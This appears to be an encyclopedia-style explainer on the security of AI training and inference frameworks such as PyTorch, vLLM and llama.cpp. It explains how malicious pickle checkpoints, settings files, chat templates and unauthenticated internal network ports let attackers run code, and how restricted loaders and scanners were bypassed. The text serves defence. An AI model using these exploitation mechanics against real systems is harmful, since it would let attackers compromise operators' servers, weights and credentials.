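# Security requirements for AI training and inference frameworks

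## What are training and inference frameworks?

Training and inference frameworks are reusable software for building and running AI models. PyTorch, which Meta started, and Google's JAX are mainly for training. vLLM and SGLang are for inference, which means running a finished model to get answers. Very few organisations write this software themselves, so a laboratory with a supercomputer and a town council with a chatbot on one rented machine can use the same packages, and a flaw in one of them is a problem for both.

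Security requirements for frameworks are rules meant to make such flaws rare and limit the damage they cause. They come from laws, technical standards, and the projects' own policies. Different requirements apply to the maintainers who develop a framework, the integrators who build it into a product, and the operators who run it. One company can have all three roles.

### From training code to a user's question

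Apertus 1.5, a Swiss language model from October 2026, is a convenient example because its developers published nearly everything about it. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behaviour.

A training program runs text through the model, compares the model's guess at the next token (a word or a piece of one) with the real one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The first Apertus was trained on 15 trillion, and version 1.5 on roughly 4 trillion more for the small model and 2 trillion more for the large one. A framework such as PyTorch or JAX supplies the reusable parts of the program, which do arithmetic on huge arrays of numbers, calculate which way each weight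 should move, and translate these operations into instructions for a GPU, the kind of processor that does most AI work. *Understanding LLM-Centric Challenges for Deep Learning Frameworks* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also lists ready-made building blocks for models, memory and processor management, and tools that adapt a finished model to the machine it will run on.

A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and training needs several times that for intermediate results, which is more than a single GPU can hold. NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed are toolkits built on PyTorch that split a model across many GPUs and synchronize the GPUs' work. The Apertus team used its own modified copy of Megatron-LM and measured its speed on 256 machines with four GPUs each, or about a thousand GPUs. Ray is more general and can distribute almost any Python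 workload, from data preparation to serving, across a group of machines. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray* (2025) put Ray's downloads at 237 million.

The training program periodically writes a checkpoint, a saved file of the weights, often with settings and the state of the training run. If a machine fails, the run can resume from the checkpoint. Checkpoints also carry a model from one tool to the next. Apertus was trained first with Megatron-LM and later with FSDP, PyTorch's own tool for splitting a model over GPUs, so one program had to read a checkpoint another had written. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a framework for the later stages of training that also supports both tools. It uses Megatron-LM by default, for very large models, and offers FSDP for people who want to load a downloaded model without converting it.

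Inference frameworks are also used during training. In one late stage of Apertus's training, the model used SGLang to generate several answers to each prompt, a second model scored them, and FSDP adjusted the weights towards the better answers. For the 70-billion-weight model, this took 144 machines, 128 for training and 16 for scoring. A further stage, for the smaller model only, used vLLM in place of SGLang. A flaw in an inference framework can therefore affect the cluster that produces the weights, as well as the servers that later answer the public.

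The team then published the finished models and checkpoints from the intermediate stages on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models. Anyone who accepts the use policy can download them.

To use such a download, an operator loads it into an inference server, an inference framework that runs as a network service and answers requests with the model's output. vLLM and SGLang are common in data centres. TensorRT-LLM is NVIDIA's engine for its own GPUs. Triton Inference Server, also from NVIDIA, serves many kinds of models through one network service and passes each request to a suitable engine. llama.cpp runs models on ordinary servers and laptops. For running a given model, these programs are largely interchangeable. When NVIDIA released its Nemotron 3 Ultra model in June 2026, vLLM (2026) and LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) both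 announced same-day support. For the speed comparisons in the *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra Technical Report*, NVIDIA ran its own model on TensorRT-LLM and the competing models on vLLM.

*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens to a user's question inside the server. At start-up, the engine reads its configuration, loads the model and opens a network port. When a request arrives, a parser reads the prompt and any settings sent with it, and a job manager schedules the request alongside others under way. The engine turns the text into tokens, generates new tokens one after another, turns these back into text and sends them off. Meanwhile, a resource manager controls memory, including a cache of intermediate results that saves the engine from repeating calculations. If the model spans several servers, another component passes messages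 between them. Each of these parts handles something from outside the program, such as a model file, a user's text or a message from another machine.

### The layer between chips and applications

Engineers picture AI software as a stack, with hardware and its drivers at the bottom, frameworks in the middle, and models and applications at the top. The Chinese government's official description of the AI industry also includes frameworks as one of four layers. *Ray is Joining The PyTorch Foundation* divides the middle layer further, into PyTorch as the framework, vLLM for inference, Ray for distributed computing, and Kubernetes for orchestration. Kubernetes is a general tool for managing programs on a cluster, but the other three are all frameworks under the broader definition used for security purposes.

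The stack has many options at the top and bottom but few in the middle, where PyTorch sits. vLLM runs on top of PyTorch and uses it to support NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon chips, as PyTorch explained when it took on vLLM as a hosted project. In October 2026, PyTorch (2026) described new open-source software that runs PyTorch programs on Google's TPUs and on Amazon's Trainium chips, in Amazon's case after a change to a single setting. This helps operators switch chip suppliers, but switching does little to reduce their reliance on PyTorch.

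The PyTorch Foundation hosts PyTorch, vLLM, DeepSpeed, Ray and Safetensors, a file format for weights, according to *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* (Simpson, 2026). The code changes quickly. PyTorch had three releases in the third quarter of 2026, and vLLM has one every two weeks. vLLM's developers recently deleted 37,000 lines when they retired an old part of the engine. An operator who tests each vLLM release for a month before installing it will always be about two versions behind and will get security fixes a month late.

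### What an attacker stands to gain

A framework needs access to the most valuable things on the machine. It holds the weights in memory, reads the training data, and controls expensive processors. It often also needs passwords or keys for cloud storage to fetch that data and store checkpoints.

A company's private weights may be most of what it has to sell. The weights of Apertus are public, so nobody needs to steal them, but an attacker would still have reason to alter them before publication, because everyone who downloaded the model would receive the altered version. Training data can also be confidential, and deleting it after training does not fully protect it. PyTorch's *Security Policy* warns that others may be able to recover data from the trained weights.

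More ordinary thieves want the processors, and they need no exotic techniques. Nemotron 3 Ultra, at 16-bit precision, needs sixteen of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, and whoever takes over such a server can use them at someone else's expense. PyTorch's maintainers describe the GPUs in their own test machines as a lucrative target, so they require approval before an outside contributor's code runs there. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) notes that if operators leave an inference server open without a password, an attacker can use up its GPU time, copy the model or poison it. It adds that a configuration file left readable over the web can expose the keys to an organisation's accounts with AI providers.

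### Three routes of attack

Security engineers most fear remote code execution, in which a flaw lets an attacker run code of their choice on someone else's machine. That code has the same rights as the framework, so it can reach all the weights, data, keys and processors that the framework can. Attackers have three main ways to achieve this, and PyTorch's policy addresses each.

An attacker can give the framework a malicious file. PyTorch's security policy states that "Pytorch models are programs". Many checkpoints use pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects, which can run code when a program reads it, as *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) explains. The victim has to load the file, but people who use public model repositories regularly load files from strangers. PyTorch has a restricted loading mode for such cases, which the policy included with version 2.6.0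 called "secure to our knowledge". In January 2026 the GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) described a flaw in this mode that could let a crafted checkpoint corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code.

An attacker can also send the framework a hostile message. The attacker only needs to reach the right network port, and nobody at the victim's end has to open anything. The obvious target is the port that receives users' questions, but the ports that machines in a cluster use to communicate with each other are often weaker, because their designers assumed a private network. PyTorch's policy acknowledges that its distributed features have no authorisation or encryption, for speed, and that they accept connections from anywhere and execute the work they receive. Anyone on the same network can run code through them.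 The maintainers do not count this as a vulnerability, because they never intended these features for untrusted networks, and they leave it to operators to restrict access. One of the main questions for a security standard is whether this division of responsibility is fair.

llama.cpp had a flaw of this kind in November 2026. Its optional component for spreading a model over several machines skipped a safety check when a message contained an empty block of numbers, and the program then wrote to memory it should not have touched. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reported that the security company VulnCheck disclosed the flaw on 26 November, two days after the fix came out.

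This flaw is CVE-2026-137567. CVE is the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, and it gives each one a unique number so that people and tools can be sure they mean the same flaw. An entry usually also has a CVSS score, which rates the flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The llama.cpp flaw scores 9.8 and the PyTorch checkpoint flaw 8.8. The assessors of the PyTorch flaw judged that an attacker could exploit it over a network, with little difficulty and no account on the system, and with high impact on secrecy, integrity and availability, but only if a user loads the file. If no user action were needed, the CVSS formula would give 9.8. The score measures severity, not likelihood, and a llama.cpp server is not exposed to the 9.8 flaw unless the optional component is switched on.

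The remaining route is a tampered copy of the framework, in which the operator installs what looks like a normal new version but already contains the attacker's code. LiteLLM is a gateway program that gives applications a single interface to more than a hundred AI services. It is related to the frameworks but isn't one of them, and its compromise in October 2026 shows the pattern. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers with stolen developer tokens got malicious versions onto Docker and PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The release stole credentials and installed a backdoor, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). LiteLLM's own release pipeline, the automated steps that build, sign and publish a new version, had signed the malicious release.

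A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or files they obtain from someone else. The classic example is a tampered software release, but a malicious checkpoint on a public repository also fits the definition. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats models, loading scripts, inference servers and third-party packages as one supply chain. When setting requirements, it is better to separate tampered releases from malicious checkpoints, because a safer loading function protects against a malicious checkpoint but not against a tampered copy of PyTorch, which contains the loading function.

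### Why dependencies matter

Installing a framework also installs its dependencies, which are the other software packages it needs in order to work. For example, vLLM needs PyTorch, and PyTorch needs further packages. The operator never chose most of these packages by name, and any of them can be tampered with.

Suppose an installation contains 200 packages, and that each has a 0.1% chance of compromise in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that a particular package gets through the year safely is 0.999. The chance that all 200 do is 0.999 multiplied by itself 200 times, so the chance of at least one compromise is

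1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 0.18

or about 18%. With 20 packages it would be 2%, and with 1,000 it would be 63%. A risk that looks negligible for one package is hard to ignore for the collection.

The figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured a 0.1% rate, and real risks are neither equal nor independent. If one neglected package among the 200 carries a 5% risk and the others stay at 0.1%, the total rises to about 22%. The risks are not independent because one break-in can lead to another. LiteLLM had already been attacked in March 2026. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean write-up of the October incident, reports that the attackers in March had stolen a publishing token through Trivy, a security scanner on which LiteLLM depended.

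Links of this sort can raise the chance of at least one compromise only slightly above 18%. With 200 packages at 0.1% each, that chance cannot exceed 20%, the sum of the separate risks, however the packages are connected. It also cannot fall below 0.1%, which is the chance if a single cause compromises all 200 packages together. That event would be much rarer but much worse.

A compromised package also harms only some of its users. The malicious LiteLLM version affected people who installed the package from PyPI between 11:39 and 13:23 UTC on 21 October without specifying a version number, and people who ran certain Docker images over a slightly longer period. To tell whether they were affected, operators need a record of what is installed where. A software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components, is meant to provide that record.

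## How can opening a model file run an attacker's code?

Some model files contain instructions as well as weights, and the program that opens the file runs those instructions. The best-known format of this kind is pickle, which PyTorch uses by default to save checkpoints. Python's documentation warns that pickle "is not secure" and advises people to unpickle only data they trust.

PyTorch's maintainers have limited what a pickle can do, which stops the simplest attacks, but researchers have since found ways around these limits. They have also found much the same weakness in settings files that don't use pickle.

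### How pickle rebuilds an object

While a program runs, a model exists in memory as many linked objects, such as arrays of weights and dictionaries of layer names. Saving the model turns these objects into a sequence of bytes, and deserialization turns the bytes back into objects. A simple format would store only the values and leave the loading program to do the rest. Python's pickle format has to handle almost any Python object, including types that programmers define themselves, so a pickle file is a short program. Python's unpickler runs it one instruction at a time and keeps intermediate results on a stack, where items are added and removed at the top.

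Suppose a file holds a dictionary with a single array of weights. The unpickler does roughly the following:

1. It reads the name of Python's dictionary class, imports the module that contains it and puts the class on the stack.
2. It calls the class, which creates an empty dictionary.
3. It puts the text "layer1.weight" on the stack, to serve as a label.
4. It reads the name of a PyTorch function that rebuilds arrays, imports it and puts it on the stack.
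5. It puts the function's arguments on the stack, including the array's shape and the location of the numbers.
6. It calls the function with these arguments, which produces the array.
7. It stores the array in the dictionary under its label and stops.

Steps 4 to 6 are dangerous because whoever made the file chose the name in step 4. According to Python's documentation, unpickling by default imports any class it finds in the data. The same instruction can name a function that starts another program, and step 5 can then supply the command to run. The standard unpickler has no list of functions that belong in a model, so it makes this call just as it would the harmless one.

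The attacker's command runs during loading, so inspecting the loaded object afterward is too late to stop it. Loading can still produce a working model after the command runs, in which case the victim sees nothing unusual.

A PyTorch checkpoint is a ZIP archive. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, a file called data.pkl holds the pickled structure, and a separate folder holds the raw numbers. The part that can run code is data.pkl, which is tiny, so almost all of a 140-gigabyte checkpoint is harmless.

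Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes malicious PyTorch files on Hugging Face that run system commands when someone loads them. Malicious files can also come from insiders. According to the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki in *BC-Breaking Change*, an intern at ByteDance attacked training on a large cluster partly by putting code into checkpoints. Some frameworks also send pickles between machines, so an attacker may not need anyone to open a file.

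### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch responded by adding a second, more restricted unpickler for the same files, which developers select by setting the `weights_only` option when they load a checkpoint. This unpickler imports nothing. It checks each name in the file against an allowlist of permitted classes and functions, and stops with an error if the name is missing. *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, the 2022 change that introduced the option, permitted numbers, text, lists, dictionaries, tensors (the arrays in which frameworks hold weights) and a few related types. The allowlist includes PyTorch's own function for rebuilding tensors but excludes functions that start other programs.

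PyTorch's restricted loading mode was off by default for more than two years. PyTorch began warning about this in version 2.4 and turned the mode on by default in version 2.6, released in January 2025. mikaylagawarecki reasonably expected the change to improve safety "incrementally".

The restricted mode also refuses to load many older checkpoints, because they store a complete model object instead of a plain dictionary of weights. The error message tells the developer to either switch the restriction off or add the missing classes to the allowlist, and to do so only if the source is trustworthy. Switching the restriction off is quicker. In March 2025, *Fix* (gimdonghui, 2025) restored compatibility for a text-to-speech program by adding "weights_only=False" to the two lines that load its files. Everyone who ran that version therefore loaded those files with ordinary pickle, regardless of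 PyTorch's default.

Operators can reverse such a choice without editing the program. PyTorch documents an environment variable that forces the restricted mode on every load, even where a developer has switched it off. The text-to-speech program would then fail to load an old checkpoint instead of running any code in it. However, the operator has to know that the variable exists.

Libraries built on PyTorch can have their own unsafe loading code. In July 2026, Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* described a flaw in a widely used library of image models. The flaw let a malicious checkpoint run code, and version 1.0.26 of the library fixes it.

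### Flaws in the restricted mode

In April 2025 the GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) recorded CVE-2025-32434, a way to run code through a model file even with weights_only enabled. Zhou and Song (2025) explained the cause in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, presented at the DEF CON security conference that August. PyTorch's loading function accepted TorchScript files even in restricted mode. TorchScript is a format for running PyTorch models in programs without Python. According to PyTorch's documentation for version 2.6, its files contain a model's methods, which are code, as well as its weights. The restricted unpickler controlled what a pickle could call, but TorchScript code did not go through it, and Zhou and Song found several flaws in how PyTorch handled that code that led to remote code execution.

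The flaw affected PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1. Version 2.6.0, released almost three months before the advisory, fixed it by rejecting TorchScript files in restricted mode. Operators who updated promptly were protected before most attackers could have heard of the flaw. Those still on 2.5.1 remained vulnerable, even if they had followed PyTorch's advice and turned on restricted mode.

On 27 October 2025 PyTorch added a list of the restricted mode's limitations to its documentation, and the list is still there in version 2.13. The mode does not prevent denial of service, where a file makes the program hang or crash. The maintainers try to prevent memory corruption but say it might still be possible. Loading can also succeed but produce an odd object that later causes corruption in the user's own code. This is a much weaker promise than the "secure to our knowledge" of version 2.6.

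An example appeared three months later with CVE-2026-24747, the checkpoint flaw mentioned earlier with a score of 8.8, which Zhou also found. The GitHub Advisory Database lists two causes. The restricted unpickler would carry out step 7, storing an item in a dictionary, on objects that were not dictionaries. It also did not check whether the amount of data a file declared matched the amount it contained.

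A file might declare an array of one million four-byte numbers but supply only sixteen bytes of data. The program sets aside sixteen bytes of memory, then treats roughly the next four million bytes as part of the array too. Reading the array reveals whatever else the program keeps there, and writing to it overwrites that material. Programmers call this a heap buffer overflow. A skilled attacker can sometimes arrange the overwriting so that the program runs the attacker's code. The allowlist doesn't prevent this, because every function the file names is permitted.

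*New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) describes an overflow with the same cause. Cherny's employer, the security company Cato Networks, reported it to Meta on 23 December 2025. Meta closed the report as out of scope on 29 January 2026, two days after the advisory for CVE-2026-24747 came out. The overflow may well be the flaw in that advisory, in which case version 2.10.0 fixes it, but neither account mentions the other. Cherny claims full remote code execution but explains only the overflow, and the advisory's claim is more cautious.

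Meta's answer is hard to reconcile with the advisory. It is unclear why one case of memory corruption in restricted mode received a CVE number and a fix, as a vulnerability would, while the other was out of scope as a documented limitation. A researcher who finds a third case can't know which treatment to expect.

The severity ratings also need careful comparison. The advisory for the 2025 flaw rates it critical and records that an attack needs no user action, while the 2026 advisory gives a rating of high and records that a user must act. Both attacks require a person or an automated program to load a file, so the ratings differ partly because the assessors judged differently whether that counts as user action.

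An error in the GitHub Advisory Database may matter more to operators. The entry for the 2026 flaw names the affected package as "pytorch" and lists two very old versions. The package that people install from PyPI is called "torch", which the 2025 entry names correctly. A tool that checked an operator's installed packages against the 2026 entry alone would give no warning about torch 2.9, which has the flaw.

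Fixes also reach some users late. In mid-2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still listed the PyTorch packages in two releases of the Debian operating system as vulnerable. One of those packages was version 2.6.0, which fixes the TorchScript flaw but not CVE-2026-24747.

In 2026, Comparitech's newsletter *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?* reported on a TorchScript demonstration at the Black Hat Asia conference. According to the newsletter, a TorchScript file reached a memory flaw despite the weights_only setting and led to code running on a live installation of OpenSearch, a search program. The newsletter doesn't give a PyTorch version or a CVE number, so the demonstration may have used the older gap.

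### Settings files that name code

Replacing pickle with a plain text format does not solve the problem by itself. Weights are only numbers, so a framework also needs to know which layers to build and how large to make them. A settings file supplies this information, usually by naming each component and giving its arguments. If the framework looks up and calls any name in the file, an attacker can use the settings file to do everything that steps 4 to 6 of the pickle did.

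Keras, another framework, went through much the same sequence as PyTorch. Its Lambda layer lets a model's author use any Python function as a layer and saves that function with the model. In Keras versions before 2.13, a model from an attacker could therefore run the attacker's code, a vulnerability recorded as CVE-2024-3660. Version 2.13 added a safe mode that refuses to load Lambda layers from files in Keras's newer format.

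A later vulnerability, CVE-2025-1550, affected the newer Keras format. This format is an archive with a settings file written in JSON, a plain text format that cannot run code itself. An attacker could edit the JSON to name any Python module and function, along with arguments, and Keras would call that function during loading, even in safe mode. Safe mode blocked the one component known to carry code but did not restrict the general mechanism for looking up components. Keras 3.9.0 fixed the vulnerability.

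Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found similar flaws in three Python libraries: NVIDIA's NeMo, for building language and speech models; Salesforce's Uni2TS, for forecasting; and Apple's FlexTok, for images. In each, a model file with malicious metadata could run code as soon as someone loaded it. All three libraries passed the metadata to Hydra, a configuration tool from Meta that can create an object from a name and a set of arguments. Hydra accepts the name of almost any function, so an attacker could use the metadata to make it call a function that runs their code. NeMo version 2.3.2 fixes the flaw in that library, CVE-2025-23304.

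Three separate companies made this mistake. Their developers had probably not thought of reading a settings file as running a program. A reviewer who searched the libraries for pickle would also have missed it. It would have been better to look for every place where text from a file decides which function the program calls.

Chat templates are a less obvious kind of setting. A chat template is text with simple logic that formats each user message the way a particular model expects. GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses, stores the template in the same file as the weights. The logic is written in a template language, and a program that runs it without proper safeguards can give it access to the rest of the machine. In llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python, the vulnerability CVE-2024-34359 let a malicious template run commands.

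A template can also do harm without any flaw in the framework. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows remote-control program in the bytes after the last weights. Loading the model did not start the program. The attacker later changed the chat template so that the model would print a command for unpacking the program, but still relied on the user to run that command.

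The five models had 2,428 downloads in total. Many of the people who downloaded them may never have seen or run the command, so the count doesn't measure infections, although the title calls these victims. A second campaign in the same scan targeted coding agents, AI systems that write software and often run commands themselves, so the attacker may not need to persuade a person to run anything.

### Permission to run a model's code

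Some models openly include code. When researchers invent a new design, existing libraries lack the code to build it, so the researchers put that code in Python files next to the weights in the repository. Hugging Face's Transformers, the most common library for loading such models, runs these files only if the user turns on an option called trust_remote_code, which is off by default.

Under this arrangement, the user at least knows that code will run, but it works only if every program in between leaves the decision to the user. Cherny found that several parts of NeMo instead had the option permanently set to "on", so importing any model from Hugging Face ran whatever Python files came with it, without a warning. An attacker could have published a model under a well-known name with one character changed, such as "meta-1lama" with a digit in place of the first letter l. The flaw, CVE-2025-33236,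 has a CVSS score of 7.8. Cato reported it in September 2025, and public disclosure followed in February 2026.

The libraries that offer the choice have had trouble enforcing it. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws in Hugging Face's image-generation library, each of which let a malicious repository run code on a machine that loaded it. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a milder flaw in Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1, which downloaded one type of custom code to disk before asking for the user's consent. The library still did not run the code without permission, so an attacker would have needed another flaw to make use of it.

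PyTorch has a similar feature, torch.hub, which fetches a model and its code from a repository. Up to version 2.10, it printed a warning and continued. From version 2.11, it requires the user's confirmation unless the repository is on a trusted list, according to PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.11.0* release notes.

A confirmation prompt helps a person who has some reason to doubt the model's source, but someone who needs the model and cannot read its code has little to base a decision on. An automated system has nobody to answer the prompt, so the developer sets the answer to "yes" in advance for every model the system loads. PyTorch's security policy recommends distributing the weights and code separately, which would at least let an organisation review the code once and then accept new weights without repeating the review.

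### Data-only formats, restricted loaders and scanners

Three common defences are a file format that holds only data, a restricted loader, and a scanner that looks for malicious content before anyone opens the file. The table compares an example of each against the attacks described so far.

| Hostile content | Safetensors (data-only format) | weights_only (restricted loader) | PickleScan (scanner) |
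| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A pickle that calls a dangerous function | The format cannot hold one | Refuses it, if the mode is on | Reports it, if the function is on its blocklist |
| A false size or misplaced instruction | Depends on the checks in the reader | Accepted some before version 2.10.0 | Looks for dangerous calls, not for this |
| A settings file that names code | No protection | No protection | No protection |

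Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed, is the simplest of the three. A file starts with the length of its header, followed by the header itself, which lists each array's name, number type, shape and position, and then the raw numbers. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* compares the format to a table of contents. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so a loader has no calls to block and needs no allowlist.

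According to PyTorch's policy, safetensors is the safest option but supports the least. It holds arrays and short text notes, which is enough for publishing a finished model. A training program must save other objects, such as its place in the training data, somewhere else, and a developer in a hurry may well use a pickle file.

Converting old pickle files to safetensors is also a problem, because it usually requires loading them. Hugging Face runs a service that converts models for their owners. In February 2024 The Hacker News reported that the security company HiddenLayer had found a way to compromise this service. An attacker could then hijack models that people submitted for conversion and send malicious changes to other repositories in the service's name.

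Data-only formats still need code to parse them, and parsers have bugs. A parser that used a false size from a safetensors header without checking it could overflow just as PyTorch did. The main safetensors library is written in Rust, which prevents most errors of this kind, and an outside audit in 2023 found no way for a file to run code. llama.cpp is written in C and C++, which don't have this protection. CVE-2024-21802 is a heap overflow in its GGUF parser that an attacker could exploit with a crafted file to run code, even though GGUF, like safetensors, has no instruction for calling Python functions.

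These parser bugs are serious, but they still leave an operator much better off than pickle does, because a maintainer can fix an overflow without affecting any legitimate file. Pickle can call functions by design, and removing that ability breaks old checkpoints, as happened with PyTorch 2.6.

Scanners need no change to existing files, and a repository can run one on every upload. PickleScan, the best known, reads a pickle's instructions without executing them and compares the names it finds with a blocklist of dangerous ones. Hugging Face uses it. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) described three ways past it, each with a CVSS score of 9.3:

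- CVE-2025-10155: PickleScan chose how to read a file from its extension. If the extension did not match the contents, the scan failed with an error and found nothing. PyTorch looks at the contents, so it loaded the file normally.
- CVE-2025-10156: PickleScan stopped with an error if a checksum in the ZIP archive was wrong. PyTorch does not check these checksums when it loads a file.
- CVE-2025-10157: PickleScan looked for the exact names of blocked modules. A file that named a component inside a blocked module got the label "suspicious" instead of "dangerous".

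JFrog reported all three on 29 June 2025, and version 0.0.31 fixed them on 2 September.

The extension and checksum flaws both arise because the scanner and the loader are separate programs that can read the same file differently. Whenever they do, an attacker can write a file that appears empty or broken to the scanner but still works in the loader. PyTorch's developers had no reason to see the loader's behavior as a flaw, since their documentation says it will accept a file saved without checksums, even if other tools report errors. The scanner's maintainers will always have to keep their program consistent with the loader, and any PyTorch release can add to that work.

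Operators can limit the damage by removing any model whose scan ends in an error, as JFrog recommends. This would have stopped both of these bypasses. The remaining bypass would still have worked wherever people allowed "suspicious" files.

It also points to a general weakness of blocklists, since someone has to think of every dangerous function in advance. Python's standard library is large, and any package on the victim's machine may add more. The restricted loader instead refuses everything that is not on its list. JFrog nevertheless prefers a well-maintained blocklist, arguing that strict allowlists slow developers down and tempt them to switch the protection off. JFrog sells a scanning service, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the text-to-speech program is a case where developers did switch the protection off.

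The argument is stronger for a repository than for a framework. Hugging Face cannot refuse every unfamiliar file without rejecting many harmless ones, so a scanner that catches most known attacks is useful there. A framework opens the file and controls what runs, so it can be strict, provided that the exceptions are narrow. Adding one class to the allowlist is a narrow exception, but the first option listed in PyTorch's error message is setting `weights_only` to false, which is a broad one.

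None of the three defences deals with a settings file that names code, and a signature on the file would show only who published it, so the remaining defence is isolation. PyTorch, JFrog and Cherny all recommend opening untrusted models in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the system, and Cherny adds that the sandbox should not be a machine with production credentials. For an old pickle, an operator can load the file once in a sandbox with no network access, save the weights as safetensors, and delete everything else. The settings must then come from a source the operator trusts or from a person who has read them.

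## How are frameworks attacked over the network?

A running framework usually has several network ports open. One receives users' requests, others carry work and results between the framework's own processes, and another may let administrators load models or change settings. Anyone who can connect to one of these ports can try sending it a hostile message.

Many of the worst recent flaws were in the internal ports, where the usual defence is to keep outsiders off the network. A long dispute over Ray, which attackers have been exploiting since 2023, is about how far a framework may rely on this defence.

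### Why one model runs as many processes

H100 GPUs have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so a 140-gigabyte model needs at least two of them, and usually more. In the most common arrangement, each GPU holds a slice of every layer and calculates part of that layer's result. The GPUs then exchange these partial results, typically twice per layer. At that rate, a model with 80 layers needs 160 exchanges for each token, or 8,000 a second at 50 tokens a second. That leaves 125 microseconds for each exchange and the arithmetic that goes with it.

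Operators also separate CPU work from GPU work. A Python process normally runs only one thread of Python code at a time, so a process busy turning text into tokens can leave an expensive GPU idle. hungchun0201's *vLLM V1 EngineCore & IPC Architecture* explains that vLLM therefore runs its front end and engine separately and connects them with ZeroMQ, a messaging library. PyTorch has described a gateway that goes further by preparing text and images in a separate program before passing them to vLLM, SGLang or TensorRT-LLM. According to daily.dev, this raised throughput by up to 3.5 times for long prompts.

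Large services often split inference between two groups of machines, which is called disaggregated serving. One group processes prompts and sends its intermediate results to the other, which generates the answers. The stages are separated because processing a prompt all at once takes a lot of arithmetic, while generating an answer one token at a time depends more on how fast the GPU can read memory. Some operators add a shared cache server, so that requests with the same long opening need only one calculation of that part.

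Each split adds a channel between processes, and often between machines. Designers assumed a private network, partly because one organisation normally owns all the machines and partly for speed. With 125 microseconds per exchange, they understandably left the traffic between GPUs unencrypted.

The speed argument is much weaker for the messages that coordinate the work, which are smaller and less frequent, and it doesn't justify using pickle at all. vLLM's newer engine encodes its messages in MessagePack, a compact data format, for efficiency. Pickle's appeal is convenience, since a programmer can send almost any Python object with one line of code.

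### From a message to running code

LMCache is an open-source cache server for vLLM and similar engines. On 7 October 2026, JFrog disclosed CVE-2026-105192, a flaw that let anyone who could reach the server run code on it without logging in. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) and OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) explain how it worked:

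1. The attacker connected to the port that inference workers use. The server asked for no password or key.
2. The attacker sent one message in MessagePack, with part of it labelled as a special type of object.
3. The server passed that part to pickle to rebuild the object.
4. Pickle ran the instructions it found there, as it does when someone opens a malicious checkpoint.
5. Only afterwards would the server have checked what type of message it had received.

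The third step shows that a project can adopt a data-only format and still be vulnerable through pickle. LMCache's messages already used MessagePack, but the developers had put pickled data in one of the format's extension types. A reviewer who checked only the name of the format would have missed it.

By default, the cache server listened only on localhost, so other machines could not connect to it. JFrog's score of 9.8 applies only if an operator gave the server an address that other machines can reach. But sharing a cache between machines requires such an address, and LMCache's own Kubernetes example made the server listen on every network interface. An operator who copied the example was exposed to everyone on the same network. In the official container images, the server also ran as root, so the attacker's code ran with full rights.

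The Hacker News reported that no fix existed, but one came out within ten days, in version 0.5.6. According to OffSeq, the developers removed pickle, allowed only a fixed list of message types, set the example deployments to localhost, and stopped running the containers as root. They also changed the message format, so operators probably have to upgrade the cache and its workers together.

LMDeploy, another inference framework, had a similar flaw in its disaggregated mode, with a CVSS score of 9.3. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* notes that the engine checked a message's type only after unpickling it. HOL's *CVE-2026-76850* describes how an attacker could use LMDeploy's ordinary web interface, which had no password by default, to make the engine connect to the attacker's machine as a peer and unpickle what it received. A firewall that blocked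 incoming connections to the internal port would not have prevented this, although one that limited outgoing connections might have. Version 0.16.0 fixed the flaw by replacing pickle with JSON.

### ShadowMQ and copied code

The security company Oligo described this pattern almost eleven months before the LMCache disclosure. *ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) traces it to `recv_pyobj`, a function in Python's ZeroMQ library that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. In 2024, Oligo noticed the function reading messages from a port with no authentication in Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on its models. Oligo then searched other inference frameworks and found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's research framework Sarathi-Serve.

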